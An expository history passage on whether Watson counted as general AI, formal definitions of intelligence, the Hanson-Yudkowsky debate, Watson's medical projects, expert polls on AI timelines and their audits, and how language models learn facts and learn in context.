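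Watson did learn a little during a game. After the host revealed the correct answers to the first clues in a category, the program revised its estimate of the type of answer the category required. It learned this from a few examples, but the learning only changed a setting that the builders had provided for the purpose.

In another online exchange, someone explained how a human player might work out the clue about Chicago's airports. The player thinks of American cities large enough to have two airports, recalls the airports' names, and checks whether any sounds like a battle, as Midway does. Watson could not invent such a procedure. A second person replied that the human ability to invent procedures must itself be a more complicated procedure. The first then asked why IBM had not programmed it, and the answer was that nobody knew how.

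Whether a program could invent its own procedures is closer to the real disagreement than how many tasks it could do. A general learner might well be a program too, so Watson being only a set of algorithms does not prove that software can't be general. But writing more algorithms for quiz clues was unlikely to teach anyone how to write one that invents procedures. The new algorithms were also bringing smaller gains. Ferrucci said that a new algorithm had at first improved Watson's performance by 10 or 15 percent, and that later half a percent was a good result.

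### Kurzweil's excitement and Goertzel's reply

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had long forecast human-level machines by 2029, saw Watson as a much larger step. He thought people are unique in being able to combine symbols into an idea, give that idea its own symbol, and use the new symbol in a larger structure. He called Watson "a stunning example" of computers' growing ability to do the same.

Goertzel (2011) answered in *Watson* that the program matched the text of questions against large amounts of text that might contain answers, which is very different from forming ideas. In his view, human intelligence also includes abstract thought without words, learning habits and procedures, imagining sights and sounds, and having ideas that owe little to anything heard or read. He argued that these abilities strengthen each other, and that a system like Watson "barely scratches the surface", so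 widening it would not produce the other abilities. He still expected the technologies behind Watson to play some part in human-level machines.

Watson could parse a clue's grammar, so Kurzweil was partly right about nested structures. But it did not form new concepts and reuse them, the ability he had described. Goertzel was right about Watson, though he seems to have underestimated how much a system can learn from text alone. Language models later learned to do a good deal of abstract reasoning, mainly by predicting text. They were not based on Watson's design, although in many products a model now searches for documents and checks its answer against them, much as Watson did.

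Goertzel was also "wholly confident" that within ten years Watson's descendants would do as well on the quiz without any stupid mistakes. In February 2021 the best language models still made plenty of stupid mistakes, and they were not Watson's descendants. The prediction was too early, at least if "any" is taken literally.

### A formula for "general"

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already tried to define intelligence precisely enough to compare people, animals and any possible machine. IQ scores were unsuitable because they only rank a person within a group, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Legg and Hutter also could not assume that a machine would understand instructions, so they borrowed a method from animal research, in which the experimenter rewards the right behavior and leaves the animal to work out the task.

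In their definition, an agent (a person, an animal or a program) acts in an environment, which responds with observations and rewards. Intelligence is how well the agent does across all environments that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all of them. The sum runs over the whole set.
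- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there are only two environments. One has two buttons, and pressing the correct one earns a reward. The other is a quiz. A perfect quiz player types answers in both and never tries the buttons, while a learner soon finds the right button but knows little trivia.

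| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Quiz player's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Quiz | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.031 | 0.116 |

The learner scores almost four times as high. The difference would be far greater with a real quiz, because a program that simulates *Jeopardy!* has to contain the correct answers. Those would take millions of bits, so even a perfect score would add practically nothing to the total.

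Part of this result comes from giving simple environments more weight. Legg and Hutter justified that choice with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. The choice matters in the example, because with equal weights the quiz player and the learner would both average 0.5. But adding a maze in which the learner earned 0.9 and the quiz player nothing would put the learner ahead by 0.63 to 0.33, even with equal weights. A narrow system scores badly mainly because there are so many other tasks it can't do. Equal weights are impossible with infinitely many environments, so anyone using such a measure has to favor some environments over others.

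The formula also suggests that preparing an agent for 1,000 tasks would raise its score much only if those tasks happened to be among the simplest. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so to do well in many of them it has to find out what works. However, the formula does not account for how much preparation went into a result, and the AI researcher François Chollet later proposed a definition that does. The formula's score is also impossible to calculate exactly, because no program can find the complexity of every environment. The formula gives "general" a precise meaning, but nobody could have used it to score Watson.

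### More knowledge or a better way to learn

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what a general system would need most. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, enormous rise in one AI's abilities. Yudkowsky thought this likely because he expected most of the progress to come from a few deep insights into how minds work. Hanson thought useful tools usually depend on thousands of small improvements.

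Cyc became their test case after Yudkowsky remarked that Lenat had been wasting his life on it. Hanson found Lenat's plan plausible. No other collection matched Cyc's size and range, and Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc if knowledge was as important as Lenat believed. He predicted that AIs would be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost nothing but "fake knowledge". He proposed testing a program by replacing every English word in it with a meaningless code and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well. Cyc could still derive that things of type G17 have parts of type G42, but nothing in it would connect G17 with horses. Hanson objected that people would fail the same test, because nobody could hold a conversation if every word became a random code.

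Yudkowsky then compared Cyc with a chimpanzee. He argued that a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but could not explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already did many things chimpanzees could not. He thought researchers should start with whatever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be that ability.

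Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and Hanson's prediction about reading was badly wrong. Language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc. But Yudkowsky's test was less convincing than his conclusion, because language models also receive words as arbitrary numbers and learn to use them from how they occur together in text. Cyc's symbols were therefore probably less of a problem than its lack of a powerful way to learn.

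Hanson used Watson as evidence in 2011. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scored the debate in 2023, quotes his view that recent successes came from integrating many small contributions, with "how Watson won" as an example. This describes Watson well, but Watson was a narrow system, and the dispute was about how general systems improve.

The 2023 review credits Yudkowsky with the better prediction about Cyc and Hanson with the better prediction on several other questions, most clearly computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind roughly as capable as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, and perhaps on a 1996 one, but progress after 2012 depended on enormous increases in computing power. The review reaches no conclusion about who was right on the importance of human knowledge to AI. Yudkowsky's view was supported by AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that reached superhuman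 strength at the board game Go without studying any human games, but GPT-4 supported Hanson's view because it learned from a large share of everything people had written.

Cyc was a poor test of the general question because it combined the claims that knowledge matters and that people have to enter it by hand. Language models supported the first claim and refuted the second.

### Wei Dai on harmless progress

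The person who asked about Watson in 2013 cared about the label because, in that discussion, "narrow" implied harmless and "general" implied a machine that might improve itself and become dangerous. Watson might one day be a third kind of system, one that was smarter than people but only answered questions.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote about decision theory and AI risk, replied that even if Watson surpassed people in many fields and was itself harmless, the technical progress behind it would almost certainly help someone build a more dangerous system. Dai had argued more generally in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* (2012) that building a superintelligence that shares human values seems very difficult, and that people have to solve this problem before anyone builds one that does not. Dai concluded that work that leaves less time to solve the problem, without helping to solve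 it, is harmful even if the system it produces could never hurt anyone.

Commenters asked whether statistics, speech recognition and self-driving cars counted as AI progress. Dai admitted that the argument had no natural stopping point and could even apply to computer hardware. Another commenter expected that asking researchers to give up their work would achieve almost nothing. Dai hoped only to slow progress somewhat, and had turned down offers to co-author papers for that reason.

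Watson was a weak example, because the methods behind today's general systems mostly came from other harmless narrow projects. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the rise of modern neural networks from AlexNet, a 2012 program that labeled photographs. In 2017, researchers at Google designed the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, for machine translation. Dai was right that narrow work can advance general systems, but it would have been hard to tell in 2012 which narrow work would.

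### Watson in medicine

IBM had always meant to use Watson outside television. Before the match, Ferrucci and colleagues listed healthcare, law, publishing and product support as possible uses. In 2012 IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York began preparing a version to recommend cancer treatments, and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston started a separate project. A doctor would enter a patient's details, and the program would rank the possible treatments and show evidence for each.

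Cancer treatment had no equivalent of the quiz show's archive of clues with known answers. Specialists disagree, results can take years, and much of the information is in hurried notes full of abbreviations. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering therefore taught the program their own preferences, one type of cancer at a time. According to internal IBM documents described by the medical news site STAT in 2018, the program made unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and much of its training had used a small number of invented patients. Results were better at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, where the program's advice on breast cancer agreed with that of local specialists in about 93 percent of cases, though agreement does not show that it helped patients.

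MD Anderson stopped its project in 2016 after spending about 62 million dollars. University of Texas auditors criticized how the hospital had handled contracts and payments, but stated that they were not judging whether the program worked. The hospital had also switched to a new patient records system during the project, and nobody had connected the program to it.

IBM set up a health division in 2015 and spent roughly four billion dollars on companies that held medical data and images. In 2022 it sold most of the division's data and analysis business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. By then "Watson" was a brand name for many products. The sale shows that the business had disappointed IBM, but it is weak evidence about the technology because much of what IBM sold had never been part of the quiz-playing program.

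The cancer work is better evidence. If extending a narrow system became easier with each new subject, Watson should have needed less preparation for the later cancers than for the first. Instead, specialists had to keep supplying knowledge by hand, as they had for the expert systems of the 1980s. *Watson as a Warning* blames IBM for assuming that it had a general AI. Some of IBM's advertising gave that impression, but its engineers and the hospitals' doctors spent years preparing the program for particular diseases. They would not have done so if they had thought it could learn medicine by itself, though they never tested whether it could.

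## Polls of experts and audits of their forecasts, 1973 to 2024

Kurzweil and Goertzel made their forecasts in public, but most AI researchers never did, so pollsters asked them what they expected several times between 1972 and 2023. Other researchers looked for patterns in the published forecasts.

### From three answers to one date

In most of these polls, each person names the years by which they think a certain kind of machine has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. In a hypothetical poll in 2020, a railway company asks three engineers when a machine will be able to do every job on the railway.

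| Engineer | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy | 2030 | 2040 | 2055 |
| Omar | 2040 | 2060 | 2090 |
| Ruth | 2070 | 2170 | 2370 |

The company wants a single date. If it uses only the 50 percent column, the median is 2060, but the mean is 2090 because Ruth's answer is so late. If she had said 2500, only the mean would have changed, to 2200. An early answer can't lower the mean as much, because nobody forecasts that a machine will arrive before today.

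The gap between the median and the mean can be just as large in a real poll. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) let respondents choose any year up to 5000. The 50 percent dates had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081, excluding respondents who answered "never".

Some later surveys used all three columns. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts at zero and can have a long tail, to each person's three points. Each curve shows how that person's probability rises from year to year. The researchers then averaged the curves. In 2060 Ivy's curve is at about 95 percent, Omar's at 50 and Ruth's at 7, for an average of 51, so the combined forecast reaches 50 percent in about 2059. If Ruth had said 2500, that date would have moved by only about two years.

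But a minority can have a large effect on the later part of the combined curve. Ivy and Omar are both at least 90 percent sure that the machine will arrive by 2090, yet the average does not reach 90 percent until about 2240 because Ruth's probabilities are much lower. A few doubters can therefore produce a very late 90 percent date even when most people do not expect a long wait.

### Five polls, 1972 to 2013

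The earliest known poll of this kind dates from 1972. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the answers of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level", and the graph of results has points at 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 percent expected it within twenty years, as Simon had, 32 percent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent later.

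Because Michie printed no table of these results, later writers have had trouble with them. Müller and Bostrom list 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 percent for the five options. These add up to only 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of respondents rather than percentages.

The median choice was fifty years, or 2022. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, noted that this was a longer wait than in almost any poll since. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), she added that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. No machine had adult human-level intelligence in 2022, so only those who chose the longest option could still be right.

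The next polls came more than thirty years later. In 2006, people at a conference marking fifty years of AI research voted on when, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished results. Of 123 voters, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never".

Three years later, a poll at a different conference produced far earlier dates. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the answers of 21 people at a meeting of specialists in artificial general intelligence, most of them actively working on AI. One of the pollsters was Ben Goertzel, who had answered Kurzweil about Watson. The median dates for a 50 percent chance of reaching a milestone included 2030 for passing a third-grade exam, 2040 for passing a Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to pass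 as human) and 2045 for doing Nobel-quality science.

The respondents disagreed about the order. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a summary for a magazine, quotes one who thought the exam might come first, because better language processing could be enough to pass it "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child." This respondent forecast well and distinguished answering questions from intelligence. By 2023, language models were passing much harder exams.

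The group was less accurate about the effect of money, since enormous spending on computing power turned out to matter a great deal. The pollsters asked how an extra 100 billion dollars a year would change the respondents' forecast dates (some forms said 1 billion because of a typing error). AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that most dates moved by only a few years. Many respondents thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people.

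For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) collected forms from 35 people, about 41 percent of those present, at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. Among other questions, they asked how likely Watson was to win its *Jeopardy!* match, which had not yet aired. The median estimate was 64.5 percent, very close to the share of practice games that Watson had won.

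Another question was what milestone would mean that human-level machines were at most five years away. Nine of the 24 answers involved matching or simulating an animal, from a mouse to an ape. These respondents expected machines to reach animal-level abilities before human-level ones, roughly as with Good's lizard. Language models skipped the animal stages, and could discuss Shakespeare before any robot could get around a house as well as a rat.

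In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered. The groups were people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, people from two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI.

| Poll | Answers | What machines must do | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
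|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | Pass a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The dates are medians. The strictest wording, which specified scientific creativity, common sense and social skills, produced the latest dates. Careful reading of the questions would explain this, but the groups were so small and different that it could be chance.

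### Every task and every occupation

With larger surveys, researchers could test how much the wording of questions mattered. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered in the spring of 2016. The survey asked most of them about what this account calls human-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10 percent chance within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45, or by 2061.

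Grace and colleagues asked the other respondents when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2138, 122 years after the survey.

These answers are in the wrong order. If a machine can do every task in the parcels office better and more cheaply than the clerk, it can do the clerk's job. The same is true of every other job, so the date for all occupations cannot be later than the date for all tasks, yet the survey put it 77 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had roughly the same beliefs.

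The survey's dates for single jobs have the same problem. Doing every task presumably includes doing AI research, but respondents who had gone to college in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years and the job of AI researcher in 109. Those who had gone to college in North America gave 74 and about 124 years.

One plausible explanation is that the two questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" may suggest separate skills, such as translating a page or folding a shirt, which look manageable one at a time. "Every occupation" may suggest whole jobs, including the hardest ones the respondent can think of. If so, neither date is the researchers' real forecast, because most of them had no settled forecast before they were asked.

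A smaller change in the question also moved the forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the probability would reach 50 percent, and others for the probability in a fixed year, such as 25 years ahead. Both questions were about the same probability curve, but the answers did not match. Nobody knew which version was more accurate, so the researchers averaged them.

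Press reports usually quote only the date for all tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, an article about the 2023 survey, also gives the date for all occupations, 2116, but explains the gap between the two dates as a lag between what is technically possible and what society does with it. That is probably a misreading, because the question in 2016, at least, was whether machines could be built to do each job, not whether employers would use them.

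### Thirteen years earlier in one year

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with the same definition of human-level machine intelligence. It lists 461 answers for 2022 and 1,714 for 2023. The 2022 forecast gave a 50 percent chance of reaching it by 2060, only a year earlier than the 2016 forecast, although language models had improved greatly in between. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 forecast gave the same chance by 2047, which shortened the expected wait from 38 years to 24.

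The 10 percent date moved much less, from 2029 to 2027, and the 90 percent date moved about a century earlier, from 2288 to 2186. The dates forecast for many particular skills also became much earlier.

The obvious cause is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 the following March. Researchers who had expected such systems to take much longer had good reason to move their other forecasts earlier. A change in the sample could also have contributed, because the 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences and the 2023 survey those from six conferences and journals.

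Such dates can move far without a clear reason. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that included some people who had also answered in 2016. Their combined 50 percent date moved from 2062 to 2076, a shift about as large as the one in 2023 but in the opposite direction. The group was small, and the change was not statistically significant. The 2023 shift is more likely to be real because the sample was much larger and the dates for particular skills moved in the same direction.

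Researchers were reasonable to change their minds after surprising news. But if one year's news could move the forecast date by thirteen years, the 2022 date must have rested on little evidence. The 2023 date may not have rested on much more, and another surprising year could have moved it just as far.

### An audit of 95 predictions

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied predictions that people had made outside polls. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and collected 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

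They gave each prediction a single date, which often took some interpretation. "During this century" could mean some time before 2100 or 2100 itself. Armstrong explained in *AI timeline prediction data* that in such cases he read extracts from the original papers, and only chose a date the author had given or the midpoint of a range. One of the predictions was his own from 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He no longer believed it, and counted it as a non-expert's.

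They also recorded how each author had reached the prediction. Some used a causal model, some extended a trend, and some compared AI with other technologies. Others relied on a philosophical argument or on somebody's authority.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. They found no evidence that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They did find support for the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, since predictions most often put it that far off. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had failed, and concluded that nobody had special skill at predicting when AI would arrive.

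#### The misread column

The comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. It had a column for predictions whose method was "expert authority", meaning that an expert had given an opinion without further reasons, or that someone else had relied on experts. The column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

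An expert who gave reasons counted as a non-expert. Good and Kurzweil appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, who had helped write the formula for universal intelligence, were in the non-expert group, while the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article that misquoted Minsky was in the expert group.

Armstrong supplied new figures, which Grace published, for how far ahead each group's predictions were.

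| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People trying to build general intelligence expected it soonest, other AI researchers were much more cautious, and people outside all three groups were the most doubtful. The corrected figures give no reason to think the experts were only as accurate as everyone else, but they do not show that the experts were more accurate either, because two groups can give different dates and both be wrong.

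The clustering is weaker but still present. Armstrong saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", although he warned that the data were very sparse. About three in four predictions by AI researchers outside the field of general intelligence fell outside that range.

#### What AI Impacts changed

AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection, which left 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that the median date stayed at 2030 and the mean moved only from 2040 to 2046. The project also questioned the use of a single date and recorded two instead: the earliest year by which the forecaster thought AI more likely than not, and the latest year in which the forecaster still thought it unlikely. The prediction "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives both dates, while a claim only that AI will not exist by 2050 gives just the second.

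The comparison with failed predictions has a subtler problem. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could have failed if it named 2005, but not if it named 2060. If people's forecasting habits had stayed the same, failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits than the whole collection. In fact, both had waits of around twenty years. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that this resemblance is evidence that habits had changed, although it seems to show that they had not. It is more useful to compare earlier and later predictions directly. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waits, but public predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic.

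No analysis could have made the collection representative. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of the forecasts came from the first AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Apart from the 63 answers to Michie's poll, only eleven forecasts were from before 1980. The idea that AI researchers had always promised human-level machines in twenty years rests largely on those few public statements.

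### Who answered and what they could know

Polls also have a selection problem, although they reach people who would never publish a forecast. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from the conferences on artificial general intelligence. People choose that field partly because they think the goal is within reach, so their answers probably lean toward earlier dates.

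The effect was modest in this poll, with a median 50 percent date of 2040 for the general-intelligence group and 2050 for the most-cited authors. Walsh's own survey of AI and robotics experts produced medians of 2061 and 2065, close to the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. The difference between the 2006 and 2009 conferences was much larger, but the questions differed as well as the people.

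People who think a poll's question is foolish may not answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had compared early AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's poll because he considered even writing such a questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time." Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this problem by pressing 28 people who had not replied. Three then answered, and the dates they forecast were not consistently later than the rest, but three answers are too few to show whether the missing replies skewed the results.

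Response rates in the AI Impacts surveys were 21, 17 and 15 percent. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with researchers who had not replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. They also left the topic out of the invitation, so people could not decline because of it before opening the survey. Both findings and design make a badly skewed sample less likely, though respondents and non-respondents with similar careers could still hold different opinions about AI.

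A more serious objection, which applies even if everyone answers, is that most AI researchers have had no practice at turning their knowledge of how current systems work into dates. A stationmaster who predicts which trains will be late finds out the same day and can improve, but someone who forecasts human-level machines for 2060 will wait decades for a result and may never get one.

The 2016 results suggest that technical knowledge had little to do with the answers. A researcher's citations and seniority did not predict their date for human-level machine intelligence, but the region where they had gone to college did. The dates from researchers who had studied in Asia and in North America differed by 44 years overall, although the two groups had read much the same papers.

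Grace and colleagues answered that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular, and that averaging many forecasts usually beats picking one at random. They had also asked about 32 milestones so that people could later check at least the near-term forecasts. Respondents expected 20 of the milestones within ten years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the forecasts that had come due seven years later, and all but one of the results fell within the experts' 90 percent range. The exception was the video game Angry Birds, at which AI had not yet beaten people. The writer was impressed, but had doubts about the experts after reading the 2022 survey.

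This is decent evidence that researchers can forecast particular skills a few years ahead, although a range can contain the result just because it is wide. Researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of writing high-school essays by 2026, and language models were writing them about three years before that. The evidence is much weaker for forecasts of events forty years away, where the same people's answers changed by 77 years depending on how the question was worded. The expert panels of 2025 and 2026 could be scored sooner because their questions covered nearer events.

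The pollsters mostly claimed less for their results than headline writers did. Michie wrote that nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so one could only collect opinions. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to "gauge the perception" of the field, not to produce well-founded predictions.

Polls are useful as long as readers treat the dates as opinions. Without Michie's poll, Simon and Minsky would seem to speak for everyone in their field. Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents which methods would contribute most to human-level machines, and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent, followed by artificial neural networks with 40, faster hardware with 37 and large collections of data with 36. Language models came from combining the last three.

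## Language models and learning from the prompt, 2018 to 2024

Lenat thought a program needed about a million hand-written statements of common sense before it could learn much by reading. OpenAI's first GPT language model, released in 2018, started with none. It and its successors learned grammar, facts and common sense from the same text by practicing the single task of predicting what comes next.

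### How facts get into the weights

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable.

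Suppose the training text contains "Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in January 1882." At first the model's predictions after "January" are close to random. After training on a lot of text, it gives most of the probability to days and years, because those usually follow the name of a month. It can do better only if its weights carry information about Roosevelt. Every time the date appears, in a biography or a list of presidents, training makes "1882" a little more probable in similar passages. Eventually the model can complete the sentence, although nobody programmed the date into it and no single weight contains it.

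If this account is right, a model should answer few factual questions correctly when its training text lacks the facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a model trained on ordinary text answered 34.7 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, while a matching model trained on anonymized text answered 3.9 percent correctly.

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, measured how useful such knowledge was for answering questions. They took T5, a Google model that had learned by filling in gaps in text, and trained it on sample questions and answers. They then tested it on new questions with no documents to search, as in a closed-book exam. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz leagues, the smallest version got 29 percent right and the largest, with fifty times as many weights, got 50 percent. Further training on filling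 in missing names and dates raised the largest version's score to about 60 percent.

A model that has only learned to predict text may not answer a question. After "What is the capital of France?" it might produce another quiz question, because quiz questions often come in lists. Developers therefore train it further to predict good responses that people have written to sample requests. People also compare pairs of the model's responses, and more training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

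This further training mostly changes how a model uses what it knows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human feedback. But the training helped a lot on a test of whether models avoid repeating popular misconceptions.

### What changed from Watson

Watson's builders had divided question answering into stages and written programs for each. A language model has no separate stages.

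| | Watson | Language model without search |
|---|---|---|
| Source of facts | Stored documents and some databases | Weights, shaped by training text |
| Interpreting the question | Programs for grammar, type of answer and so on | The same network that produces the answer |
| Finding an answer | Searches that return several hundred candidates | A probability for every possible next token |
| Choosing | More than 50 scorers and a trained ranking | One probable token after another |
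| Evidence for a user | The passages it found | None |

Language models could handle a much wider range of requests than Watson. IBM's engineers needed weeks to adapt Watson from quiz clues to plain questions, while a language model could respond to either, or to a request for a poem. Language models also wrote fluently. When OpenAI asked people to distinguish short news articles written by GPT-3, its 2020 model, from articles written by journalists, they were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

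The models' fluency made their mistakes harder to notice. Roberts and his co-authors warned that T5 produced realistic-looking answers when its confidence was low, and gave no indication of where an answer came from. They also had no direct way to correct or remove a fact in the model, whereas the staff of the imaginary railway could fix a departure time by changing one entry in the knowledge base.

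Watson's builders had trained its confidence scores on thousands of old clues. A language model also learns its probabilities in training, and they can be accurate because the scoring rule for next-token prediction gives the best average score to probabilities that match how often each token follows. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before training on human feedback and much less so afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of another model and finds a similar pattern. Training the model to imitate good answers harmed its calibration only a little, but adding Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, harmed it a lot.

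Calibration also differed greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) looked at questions from the US medical licensing exam on which the models put about 96 percent probability on their chosen answer. GPT-4 was right on 93 percent of these and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on only 55 percent. Chatbot users would usually have seen only the answer, written with the same assurance either way.

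### A rule from three examples

Language models can also pick up a task from their input while their weights stay the same, which is in-context learning. Suppose the railway's parcels office has an eccentric tariff that no book describes. The clerk types in three past charges and the start of a fourth:

```
Ashby, 2 kg: 7
Corley, 3 kg: 9
Dunmore, 1 kg: 8
Milton, 4 kg:
```

Many rules fit the first line. Every parcel might cost 7, or the charge might be the weight plus five. The second line rules out both but still allows twice the weight plus three, which the third line rules out. Adding the weight to the number of letters in the station's name fits all three lines and gives a charge of 10 for Milton. A model that continues the text with "10" has applied a rule that the text doesn't state.

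Prediction can produce this ability because training text is full of lists, tables and exercises in which the earlier lines help to predict the later ones. Training strengthens whatever in the network uses those earlier lines. The model does not necessarily go through possible rules one at a time, as the explanation above does. It also keeps nothing after the session ends, so the clerk has to type in the examples again when she starts a new one.

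In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how well GPT-3 could learn in context. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Researchers usually prepared a model for a new task by adjusting its weights using thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues instead left GPT-3's weights unchanged and gave it instructions and examples only in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. They tried an instruction alone, one example, and as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100.

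Some of the tasks were artificial, so that they were unlikely to appear in the training text. In one, GPT-3 had to recover a word with a random symbol or space inserted between its letters, such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n".

| What the prompt contained | Recovering words | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction only | 8.3% | 64.3% |
| One example | 45.4% | 68.0% |
| Many examples | 67.2% | 71.2% |

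Examples helped far more with the symbols than with the trivia, which makes sense because examples can show a model what to do with a string of symbols but can't supply a fact it lacks. Even so, the model's TriviaQA score beat the 68.0 percent of a system that searched documents and had trained on the same kind of question. On another set of questions, taken from real web searches, that system scored 44.5 percent and the model 29.9 percent.

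GPT-3 could also use an invented word after seeing one definition. One prompt defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something, and the model wrote a sentence that began, "We screeghed at each other for several minutes".

Brown and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in its prompt or only recognized tasks it had already practiced in training. They thought the answer varied by task. Translation was clearly learned in training, while unscrambling words and using invented ones seemed the most likely to be learned from the prompt.

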